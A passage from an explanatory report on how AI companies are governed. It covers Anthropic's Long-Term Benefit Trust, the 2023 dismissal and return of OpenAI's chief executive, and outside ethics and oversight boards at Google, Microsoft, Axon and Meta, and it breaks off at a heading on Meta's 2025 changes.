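This route needs the committee, a majority of the employees' votes and at least four of the seven founders, but no outside investor. The new director might still vote with the three directors the trust chose, since employees who reject one candidate may not want to let the founders act unchecked. The trust would also keep its share and its role in the Responsible Scaling Policy. But it could no longer be sure that directors it chose would make up a majority of the board, even if it filled every seat promptly.

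The rule has a reasonable purpose. A trust that elects its own members could drift from its mission or choose a director who does not understand the company, and employees are well placed to notice. But the founders and employees are among the people the trust may have to restrain. In a dispute over releasing a profitable model, both groups might favor release for the same reason.

### Ending the trust

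The trust's Class T share has no expiration date. Before the listing, Anthropic could convert it into an ordinary share only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders agreed. The charter gave other shareholders no way to overrule the trust, so loops concluded that any such power had to be in the separate trust agreement.

A failsafe let a supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended it in 2023 by arguing that such designs are rarely right on the first attempt. The company expected the trustees to agree to most changes, and it planned to raise the required supermajority as the trust gained power, because there would be less need to experiment and more at stake.

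Critics could not judge the failsafe because Anthropic did not publish the agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made this complaint in 2024, arguing that the trust might not be independent in practice if the threshold was low or a few friendly investors could reach it. On October 22, 2026, Francis wrote that the terms were still undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its registration statement, among 33 exhibits that Rijo describes. The complaint about secrecy is therefore out of date, although the public waited more than three years for the document, until a stock market listing.

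The supermajority threshold reported before the listing was 85%, so holders of just over 15% of the votes could protect the trust. The founders' Class A shares amounted to about 10% of the company in October (7 × 240 million out of roughly 17 billion). Amazon and Google had no votes, and their shares would not count toward the supermajority, according to a reply quoted in a later update to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. If a quarter of all shares carried no vote, the founders would have had about 13% of the votes and needed only a few allies to protect the trust from investors.

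Because of the founders' new share, which votes count matters more than the exact percentage. The table applies the old 85% threshold to the new share classes in two ways.

| Votes that count | Who would have to agree to end the trust | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| All general votes | The founders, plus about 70% of Class A votes | Most of the founders, or holders of just over 30% of Class A votes |
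| Class A votes only | Holders of 85% of Class A votes | Holders of just over 15% of Class A votes |

To reach 85%, the founders would need to add 34.9 points to their 50.1%. Class A has the other 49.9 points, so they would need 70% of its votes (34.9 ÷ 49.9 = 0.70), the figure in the first row. Investors could not reach 85% and abolish the trust without the founders. In the second row, the founders' special share would give them no veto, and their ordinary shares might leave them slightly short of one. Dario Amodei could also cast the votes of two charities that own shares, under irrevocable proxies that Rijo found among the exhibits.

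An 85% threshold would protect the trust well under either method. Many shareholders do not vote, and a threshold measured against all votes, not only those cast, would count them as opposed. The special rule for one board seat is the more realistic danger, because using it takes far fewer people and avoids the publicity of a campaign to abolish the trust.

Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share passing to someone else or ceasing to exist. In its filing, the company describes these arrangements as preserving flexibility if circumstances change. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow provisions on the company's public benefit purpose even if the new holder had no commitment to it. But the new holder could choose directors who took a relaxed view of that duty.

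### Slow appointments and little safety expertise

The trust has often been slow to fill seats, including its own. Two of the original five trustees, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, had left by the spring of 2024. Christiano went to the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Matheny left because of a potential conflict of interest or the appearance of one. Neither had been replaced by May 31, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. In 2026 the trust had two vacancies of its own until Stubbs joined in October, while it also had an empty board seat to fill.

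The trustees have good reasons to take a few months to appoint a director. Anthropic's board spent a year searching for the first trustees, and a bad director could do more harm than a brief vacancy. But an empty seat, which usually matters little, matters a great deal when the board is split. The trustees could keep a list of vetted candidates, or appoint someone for six months while they search.

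The lack of AI safety expertise is harder to excuse. The critics regarded Christiano and Matheny as the trust's two AI safety experts and worried that people from other fields would replace them, which has largely happened. The four trustees in October came from global health, national security policy, central banking and astrophysics. Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell, who hold the trust's board seats, built their careers in entertainment, medicine, and business and government, respectively. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

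Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants the trustees to have, followed by national security, public policy and social enterprise. The present group is incomplete by that standard, but not obviously weak. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it emphasized that he had led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Stubbs helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and Daniela Amodei praised him for following evidence against the prevailing wisdom of his field. Narasimhan runs a company that must satisfy regulators with evidence before it can sell a drug.

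Electing directors mostly requires judging people, and these trustees have a lot of experience doing that. A Federal Reserve chair who has heard many confident forecasts may be better at questioning an executive than a specialist who has never run anything. The trustees are weaker when they must evaluate a technical claim themselves. For example, a marginal-risk argument might depend on whether a rival's model gives hackers nearly as much help as Anthropic's. The trustees cannot settle that question with general good judgment, and if they rely on Anthropic's staff to explain it, they are hearing from people who may want the report approved.

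The trustees could fix much of this quickly. They could fill the empty trustee seat with someone who has tested models for dangerous abilities, and the empty board seat with someone who has managed safety in a research laboratory. They could also hire a small technical staff that Anthropic could not dismiss. One expert among five trustees could not win a vote alone, but could tell the others which questions management has not answered.

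In 2023, Anthropic called the trust's design an experiment and was not ready to recommend it to others. It wanted the trust to focus on extreme events because it thought safety and commercial success usually supported each other in everyday decisions. This focus addresses the criticism that trustees would argue over every product, but not the complaints about vacancies and expertise, since a full board and technical knowledge matter most in extreme events.

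### Should investors be able to remove a guardian?

Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, makes the opposite criticism of such arrangements. He argues that investors should be able to remove a mission guardian, a body with power to protect a company's purpose against its owners' financial interests. Fortune reported in June 2026 that in his paper he considers Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's. Both companies pair a guardian with a public benefit corporation, but at the time a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate its trust.

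Fried compares these guardians to the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed that a separate board, which it would not control, would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. The decision brought Unilever political and financial trouble, and in 2022 it sold the Israeli business to a local company that continued the sales. The independent board then sued Unilever.

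The example supports part of Fried's case. People who choose their own successors and have no money at stake can make expensive mistakes, or pursue causes that investors never agreed to support, without losing their positions. Investors who fear this will pay less for the shares or put their money elsewhere. A company that needs tens of billions of dollars for computing power may then fall behind competitors that have no guardian. Investors could be more willing to accept trustees if there were some way to remove bad ones.

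The comparison is weaker because different people would be harmed in the two cases. If the board of Ben & Jerry's makes a bad decision, Unilever's shareholders bear most of the loss, so it is reasonable to give them a remedy. If Anthropic's investors remove a trust that was right to hold back a dangerous model, much of the harm could fall on people who own no shares and had no part in the decision. Investors would be most tempted to remove the trustees when caution was costing them the most money, which might also be when the danger was greatest.

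A high threshold is a sensible compromise between these risks. It allows removal when nearly everyone agrees that the trustees have failed, but not when a model's release is merely delayed. Another option would be to let shareholders ask a court to replace trustees who neglect their duties, while leaving the trust's powers unchanged. This would protect investors against incompetent trustees without letting them abolish the trust because they dislike its decisions.

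Anthropic's structure after the listing does not closely follow Fried's reasoning. His argument is about investors, and public shareholders now have little power of their own. The special rule for one of the trust's seats instead favors the founders and employees, who already run the company. Investors might welcome a check on the trustees, but this one would not help them if they supported the trustees' attempts to restrain management.

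## The power to dismiss the chief executive

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole organization, including the business that investors had funded. The investors had no vote on the board, so they could not legally overrule its choice of chief executive. Four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of those four directors were leaving the board.

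### The vote

The board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, its chair and OpenAI's president; chief scientist Ilya Sutskever; and three independent directors who held no equity in the company. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo of Quora, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever voted with the independent directors, giving them the four votes they needed for a majority. Altman and Brockman did not know what the others were planning.

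Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Removing him had not seemed feasible until several directors left in quick succession and most of those remaining were not obviously friendly with Altman.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, after concluding that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job (OpenAI, 2023, *OpenAI announces leadership transition*). The announcement gave no examples.

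### What the directors had not been told

The best-documented example came a year earlier, when Toner and McCauley learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, according to testimony reported by GeekWire. McCauley found it extremely concerning that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Toner was less surprised because she was used to the board not being well informed. Altman described ChatGPT as a research preview that used existing technology, and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about this launch.

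A second example is much less clear. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers contend Altman released GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. In a memo to the independent directors, Sutskever had accused Altman of lying about this review. But he said in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed it.

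The directors' case rested on more than either release alone. According to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026), Toner testified that the directors were reacting to a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley said they doubted they could trust what he told them. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

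Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*.

Four people who worked with Altman described similar behavior under oath, which is substantial evidence. Toner and McCauley had a reason to defend their decision, but Sutskever had a financial reason to protect OpenAI, since his stake, according to 97.9 WEVE, was worth about $7 billion by May 2026. Their accounts are not fully independent because the directors relied heavily on material from Murati.

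### Five days in November

On Thursday, November 16, the board told Murati that she would become interim chief executive the next day. She called Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman he was fired at noon on Friday. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power. The directors had removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay as president. He had resigned by that night, as had the head of research and several other researchers.

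Over the weekend the board discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach, but he recalled a proposal for Anthropic to take over OpenAI's leadership, which he opposed. He recalled that the other directors were much more open to the idea, Toner most of all, but that the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

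By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his OpenAI colleagues. Microsoft estimated that taking on the team would cost about $25 billion, including the cost of matching employees' pay and unvested shares.

Murati tried to rehire Altman, according to Fortune (2023). On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. Microsoft later extended the offer to all of OpenAI's employees, according to Piedmont Exedra.

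On Monday, employees published a letter demanding that the board bring back Altman and Brockman. More than 750 people signed it and threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) refers only to hundreds of signers. Sutskever signed the letter three days after the dismissal, which he had voted for. Observer reported that he later called his reversal a "Hail Mary" to keep the company from being destroyed.

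The executives had made the same argument to the board in person. Sutskever recalled them saying that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By his account, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her answer was unlikely to reassure employees deciding whether to stay, but she had a point in principle, because a nonprofit devoted to safe AI could in some circumstances serve its mission by closing a dangerous company. Sutskever could imagine such circumstances but was sure they did not exist that week.

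By Tuesday Altman was texting Microsoft's executives about possible directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board the following March. According to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*, Altman then proposed a board of Bret Taylor, D'Angelo, and Larry Summers, the former US treasury secretary. Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat. OpenAI announced his return that night.

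Musk's lawyers have used these messages to argue that Microsoft had great influence over a nonprofit in which it had no formal role. Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. The board was legally free to do so, but the directors were trying to stop their staff from leaving for Microsoft, so they had a strong reason not to choose anyone Microsoft's executives firmly opposed.

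Altman and his critics also describe his return differently. He testified that he came back at the board's invitation because he cared about the mission and the people. Musk's lawyer emphasized Altman's conditions for returning, which included the departure of the directors who had dismissed him. Both accounts can be true, because by Tuesday the directors had little choice but to invite him back on terms he would accept.

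### The WilmerHale review

The new board asked Taylor and Summers to oversee an investigation, and they chose the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. On March 8, 2024, OpenAI published a summary of their findings but not the full report.

WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible because a board can dismiss a chief executive if it decides in good faith that it should, without having to prove that it must. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Taylor told reporters that the review had found that the old board acted in good faith.

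The firm was more critical of how the directors carried out the dismissal. They had acted on a shortened timetable and had not warned important partners, investigated fully or let Altman respond to their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease problems within management and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company.

WilmerHale also concluded that the decision arose from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The summary therefore rules out the secret discovery of a dangerous model as the reason for the dismissal. The dismissal was still relevant to safety, because directors who cannot trust what a chief executive tells them cannot oversee safety, even if no particular product alarms them. So the finding is consistent with McCauley's testimony, in which she connected the board's doubts about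 its oversight to the growing stakes for AI safety.

Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and finding strongly against him would have reopened the crisis. This is a reason to treat the review with caution, though there is no evidence that they interfered with it. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but he was too far removed from the investigation to assess it. The summary also did not include a finding on whether Altman had misled the board. WilmerHale found that the directors' statement accurately described their reasons, which concerns only what the directors believed.

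### The memo

Sutskever's deposition supports WilmerHale's criticism of the process. Before the vote, he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He used disappearing email and kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever also got one claim about Altman's previous job from Murati, who had got it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. He suggested several people the directors might want to interview, but did not know whether the directors had contacted them. It had not occurred to him to speak to some of the people named in the memo himself. By 2025 he thought secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation,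 and he said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

Secrecy made the claims harder to check, because each additional interview would have increased the chance that Altman heard about the plan, and the directors had only just enough votes. Altman and Sutskever had discussed removing Toner from the board after she published an article in October that praised Anthropic, and Sutskever had at one point supported the idea. If an ally of Altman had replaced her, the board would have been split three to three. That risk may help explain the hurry, although Sutskever did not give it as the reason. The directors could still have had an outside lawyer interview a few witnesses under cover of a routine governance review, and they could have given Altman a day to respond before announcing anything.

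### Why legal control was not enough

The directors could choose any chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for that person. OpenAI's value lay largely in its researchers and engineers, who could resign at once and had an offer waiting. Microsoft's $25 billion would have averaged about $33 million for each of the 750 people who signed the letter. Stakes varied enormously, but the average shows how little many employees risked by threatening to leave.

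Investors could refuse to provide more money. Some were already pulling out of deals that would have let employees sell shares, and were considering valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. An employee expecting $2 million from such a sale could lose it under the board's plan and regain it if Altman returned.

Microsoft could have withheld computing power, without which OpenAI could not train large models or serve its customers. Altman had once said that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze the company. But Nadella (2023) said in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership. There is no public evidence that he threatened to cut off the servers, and he did not need to, because OpenAI had little use for them without its staff.

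The board might have kept some of these people on its side if it had explained its decision. Nadella testified that he never got a specific reason beyond the public statement, and called the directors' handling of the dismissal "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He suspected that jealousies might have played a part. The directors may have held back details partly because the screenshots could have identified Murati as a source. But employees then had to decide whether to back a leader they knew without being able to evaluate the accusation against him.

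The directors also had no successor who was ready and firmly on their side. They gave Murati less than a day to prepare. She privately supported the decision while talking to Altman about his return. Testimony that might have helped the board became public only years later. Shear came from outside the company and had to win over its staff during a revolt.

Finally, the directors had no important allies. They could have approached some senior researchers or another cloud provider beforehand, at the risk of a leak. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, a serious misjudgment for someone who worked with them every day. The three independent directors, who did not work at the company, were even less likely to know how employees felt.

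### Amoral drift

Companies often start with a social purpose and gradually give it up for profit. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this "amoral drift". In their model, a bidder offers to buy a company and make it more profitable but more harmful. Each small shareholder knows their vote will hardly affect the outcome, so they feel little responsibility and vote to accept the offer. Directors who want to keep their jobs then pursue profit more ruthlessly themselves, so that no bidder can promise higher profits.

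*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) argues that AI companies protected themselves against the wrong people. OpenAI and Anthropic limited the power of shareholders but gave large financial interests to employees and technology suppliers, whom the article calls "superstakeholders". Like ordinary shareholders, superstakeholders who dislike a decision can sell, complain or sue, but they can also withhold labor or computing power that the company cannot replace.

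An ordinary employee might support caution because a reckless company could fail and leave them without a job. Employees who own shares have more reason to accept risk, because a risky strategy could make them rich, and skilled AI researchers who lose their jobs can soon find others. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in the year to February 2024, so shares worth $1 million at the start would have been worth about $2.8 million at the end. Their value would have been at serious risk during the crisis.

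Sutskever's case fits the theory in one respect. Heath's *20 revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit* reports that he had $4 billion in vested shares when the board dismissed Altman. Of the four directors who voted for the dismissal, he was the only one known to have had such a stake and the only one who publicly reversed his position before the settlement. But he already held the shares when he voted, and he testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity.

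The theory also goes too far if it treats every signature on the letter as a vote for profit. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care less about safety. Others may have admired Altman or thought the board had treated him unfairly. The article acknowledges that it can only speculate about what happened. It shows more convincingly that people with money at stake and irreplaceable skills can defeat a board, whatever their reasons.

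The article considers several remedies. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals over three years. Someone would have to measure safety, and the article suggests an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust. Some dangers, however, take much longer than three years to appear. A company could also borrow money on terms that penalized it for abandoning its mission, and use the cash to pay people who would otherwise demand shares. Few investors may want to lend on those terms, particularly to companies that need tens of billions of dollars.

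### Was the board right but badly prepared?

The evidence for this is fairly good. Several insiders gave consistent accounts of Altman's behavior, and nobody disputes that ChatGPT surprised directors. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who does not advance its mission, and that it should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, and he assumed its version of the facts was true, but the principle is not controversial.

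By almost every account, including Sutskever's, the directors prepared poorly for Altman's dismissal. With better preparation, they could have had verified evidence, an explanation they could publish and a successor who had agreed to support them, though the dismissal might still have failed. They might also have changed their minds. If Altman had answered the accusations convincingly, they could have kept him and required advance notice of major releases.

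In March 2024 OpenAI announced a whistleblower hotline, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and new board committees. These could bring complaints to directors before they have to rely on one executive's screenshots. The board had most obviously lacked a plan for replacing the chief executive in an emergency, and the announcement did not mention one.

### Was the board wrong and properly stopped?

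WilmerHale's conclusion that Altman's conduct did not require his removal supports this reading, as do the unchecked claims in the memo. The directors also came close to causing the opposite of what they wanted. If hundreds of employees had moved to Microsoft, OpenAI's knowledge would have gone to an ordinary company with no nonprofit controlling it. According to LexBlog, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue similarly that the guardians at Ben & Jerry's achieved the opposite of their mission.

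The revolt was a poor test of whether the directors were right, because the employees and Microsoft had not seen their evidence. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose an observer thought the board equally likely to be right or wrong, and expected staff to revolt against 90% of mistaken dismissals and 80% of justified but unexplained ones. The revolt would then raise the probability that the board was wrong only from 50% to about 53% (0.45 ÷ 0.85). If a check blocks good decisions almost as often as bad ones, the fact that it blocked a decision is weak evidence that the decision was bad.

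Nadella testified that none of his suggestions for the new board had a background in safety because he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing. That was a reasonable aim for the company's largest investor, but it did not involve judging whether Altman had kept the directors informed.

Anthropic later gave employees a formal role in choosing a director for one of its trust's board seats. A vote under known rules is a better check than a threat to quit made over a weekend, because both sides have time to make their case. Employees can still threaten to quit even when they have a vote.

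### Can any board dismiss a popular chief executive?

The crisis shows that legal control can fail within days, but it is only one case, and the dismissal was badly handled. Microsoft happened to be able to hire almost all the staff at once, and the directors gave no one a detailed reason to support them. The directors still gained something from the settlement, since Altman returned without a board seat and accepted an investigation, and D'Angelo remained a director. Altman regained his seat less than four months later, after the investigation.

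Some later changes reduce the need to dismiss a chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, and a delay is much easier for employees to accept than a new leader. Anthropic's trust can replace directors, but the new directors would face the same difficulty removing a chief executive whom the staff supported.

Changes in OpenAI's finances have mixed effects on how freely its board could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can now offer its products through any cloud provider, so a future board would depend less on one supplier. But the 2025 restructuring also removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, so Microsoft has more to lose from a decision that sacrifices profit. Employees who have been able to sell some of their shares have less to lose from any one decision, while those still waiting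 to sell have much more to lose than in 2023.

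## Advisory councils and outside boards

Advisory councils have much less legal authority than a board of directors, and most depend on executives who want their advice or fear the publicity if they ignore it. Even OpenAI's directors, who had full legal authority over Sam Altman, could not make his 2023 dismissal last.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists five choices a company makes when it creates an ethics board: its responsibilities, its legal form, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. The paper suggests that the board could advise the directors, oversee releases and research publications, help assess risks, check how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles, or take reports from whistleblowers. Real boards usually do only one or two of these six jobs.

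### Google DeepMind's two councils

Google DeepMind relies on two councils of its own executives and staff. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. In April 2025 its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led the company's work on responsibility. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council, which analyzes risks from AGI and recommends safety measures, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The two councils work closely together.

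Ibrahim and Legg are both senior executives under Demis Hassabis, the chief executive. If Legg's council recommended holding a model back for a month, Hassabis would probably take it seriously, because Legg helped found the company and is hard to dismiss as an outsider who doesn't understand the technology. But the council might have much less influence under a successor to Legg whom Hassabis had hired and could replace.

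The AGI Safety Council has staff. Google DeepMind's job advertisement for an *AGI Safety Manager* describes an employee who runs the council's operations, helps anticipate risks from AGI and works with the research, product and policy teams. The OpenAI Foundation has no publicly known employee who does this for its safety committee. Because the manager works inside the company every day, he or she might hear about an odd test result informally, weeks before it appears in a report.

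Schuett and colleagues see the same advantage in internal boards generally but point out that members of these boards have little protection if they argue for something unpopular.

An internal committee can still affect a release. According to DeepMind, its Institutional Review Committee, which oversaw its human rights policy, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold was a favorable case for a committee because DeepMind gave the predictions away and no quarterly sales depended on the release date. It is harder to know how much either current council could slow a new version of Gemini, Google's main commercial model, while a competitor was launching its own.

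### The Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described to the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit. The two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds for new models. A model that reached a threshold needed a review before its first release, or before either company added it to another product. The reviewers' work included assessing what the model could do. By late 2023 the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

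An advantage of a joint board over a staff committee is that the members from Microsoft and OpenAI can object to the other company's plans without defying their own boss. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, answers only to OpenAI's management. However, both companies wanted to sell products based on the same models, and where their interests coincided, no one on the board represented people outside the two companies.

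In the best-known test of the joint board, Microsoft reportedly tried GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, before the model's public launch, without the board's clearance. Microsoft did not tell the users, and OpenAI had advised against the test. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* attributes this account to a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who conducted more than 100 interviews.

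Microsoft may not have considered a limited trial a deployment. That would be a generous reading of its own rules, because putting OpenAI's model into Bing looks like the kind of further use the board was supposed to review, and the trial's users, however few, were members of the public.

If the report is right, the board failed because Microsoft had a working copy of the model and could switch it on. A rule requiring two signatures is weak when one signer can act alone and explain later. The companies could have built the rule into their systems, so that the model would not answer customers' queries until someone at each company had entered an approval. Banks use dual controls like this for large transfers, partly to avoid relying on everyone to remember the policy.

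It is unclear whether the joint board still reviews models. If it does, it probably covers less than it used to. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider, so a review shared only with Microsoft no longer covers all the major ways those products reach the public.

### Google's 2019 council

In late March 2019, Google announced an outside council on AI ethics, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its eight members, all chosen by Google, were to meet four times a year and publish a report summarizing their discussions. They could not make decisions for Google. About a week after the announcement, Google shut the council down before it had met.

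Employees objected most strongly to Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. The appointment of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, revived an argument inside Google about military work. Employees circulated petitions, and Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher on the council, announced on Twitter that he was leaving.

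Schuett and colleagues conclude from this that the first appointments can decide whether a board survives, and that a company should usually let a formation committee with enough time and expertise make them. A committee could have asked employees about the candidates in private and told each candidate who else had agreed to serve. Google would then have discovered the problem before publicly announcing the eight members.

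Better preparation would not have settled the disagreement over whether someone like James belonged on the council. Google's AI products affect conservatives as well as liberals, which was a reason to include someone with her views. Her critics thought that people whom her politics could harm should not have to accept her as an authority on ethics. A council acceptable to all of Google's employees would have been rather unrepresentative of the wider public. A company can reduce this problem by letting several outside organizations, such as a medical association, a trade union and a consumer group, each nominate a member under published rules. The company then no longer has to vouch for every member's opinions, but it has to accept some members it would not have picked.

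### Axon's ethics board

Axon sells Tasers (electric-shock weapons) and body cameras to police forces. Its directors appointed the first members of its AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board, which had eleven members by 2022. The ethics board could only advise the company. It held two official meetings a year, with further contact as needed, and published two annual reports. The Policing Project, a group based at New York University's law school, gave the board staff support, did research and drafted reports.

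In 2019 the board advised Axon not to put face recognition on body cameras, because the technology was not reliable enough and did not work equally well for people of different races and sexes. Axon agreed, and for several years its cameras did not create the risk that a false match with a wanted suspect could lead an armed officer to stop an innocent person. This is probably the best example of an advisory board changing what a technology company sells.

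Axon could follow the board's advice more easily because it was not yet selling face matching on its body cameras, so it gave up possible revenue but did not have to withdraw anything from customers. The board also published its reasons, which made it awkward for Axon to ignore them. But Axon had only decided against the technology for the time being. In December 2025, when the board that gave the advice no longer existed, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras that could match faces against a watch list.

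Axon's AI ethics board collapsed in June 2022. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop Taser-armed drones for use in schools. The board had been discussing a much narrower trial by police, which most of its members opposed. According to Schuett and colleagues, Axon announced the school plan without consulting the board first, and nine of the eleven members resigned publicly. Axon paused the project.

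So the board may have influenced the company twice, through a report and through its members' resignations. Members who resign give up future influence, because they can do it only once and the company then chooses their replacements. Later that year, Axon announced a new Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, with eleven members in the United States and seven in Britain. It gives feedback on a limited number of products.

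The old board's members evidently had the courage to disagree with Axon, but they had no right to hear about a plan before the public did. Axon could have promised, for example, to bring every new weapon to the board 30 days before announcing it. Smith could still have rejected the board's advice, but he would have known that the members would say so publicly.

### How Meta's Oversight Board works

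Meta's Oversight Board rules on whether particular posts should stay on Facebook and Instagram. Meta created it partly because people across the political spectrum disliked leaving those decisions to a company that Mark Zuckerberg controls. Its legal design is the most elaborate any technology company has used for an outside board.

Meta funds a trust several years in advance. The trust funds a separate limited liability company, which contracts with and pays the Oversight Board's members. The trustees manage that company and formally appoint the members. Because the money is already in the trust, Meta's executives cannot cut off the members' pay soon after a ruling they dislike. But Meta appoints the trustees and can decline to add money when the existing funds run out, so the members have less protection in the long run.

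Meta's Oversight Board had 22 members and an annual budget of about $20 million when Schuett and colleagues described it in 2023. Its members worked part-time and reportedly earned six-figure pay. Axon paid each member of its AI ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended, or $165,000 a year for eleven people at two meetings. Meta was spending roughly 120 times as much, although its figure includes staff and Axon's leaves out travel and the Policing Project's help.

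A formation committee chose the Oversight Board's first members. Since then, a membership committee of sitting board members has proposed new ones after checking their qualifications and background. Board members, Meta and the public can suggest candidates. Members can serve up to three three-year terms. A member who wants a second term therefore has to satisfy colleagues and trustees more than Meta's managers. The bylaws also require members from different parts of the world, which matters because Meta's moderators may misread a slogan or an insult from an unfamiliar country.

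Cases usually come to the Oversight Board from users who have already lost an appeal to Meta, though Meta can refer cases too. The board picks the few it will hear, using criteria set by one of its committees. It decides by a majority of the members present. Members cannot vote by proxy, and they cannot abstain in deliberations on a case.

### Binding rulings and optional advice

Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general rules. Meta must respond publicly to those recommendations, but it can refuse them.

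The case of Donald Trump's accounts shows how the two powers work together. Facebook suspended Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. That May the board upheld the suspension but objected that Meta's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions, and it gave the company six months to choose a proportionate response. Meta settled on two years and published rules for suspending public figures during unrest. The decision was binding only for Trump's accounts, but to comply with it, Meta had to consider how it would handle similar cases.

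Most cases cost Meta far less. Restoring a single post takes a moderator a few seconds and doesn't affect the company's profits, so a perfect record of obeying such rulings is little evidence of how Meta would respond to one that was expensive to follow.

The share of recommendations that Meta adopts is a better measure, but it can also mislead. As a hypothetical example, suppose the board makes 100 recommendations. Eighty ask for clearer wording or more translation, and Meta adopts 75 of them. The other 20 would reduce Meta's revenue by reducing the time people spend on Facebook, and Meta adopts two. The overall adoption rate is 77%, but the rate for those 20 is 10%. Anyone reading a council's adoption rate therefore needs to know what the council asked for. A council can also raise its rate by asking only for things it expects to get.

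### Meta's changes of January 2025

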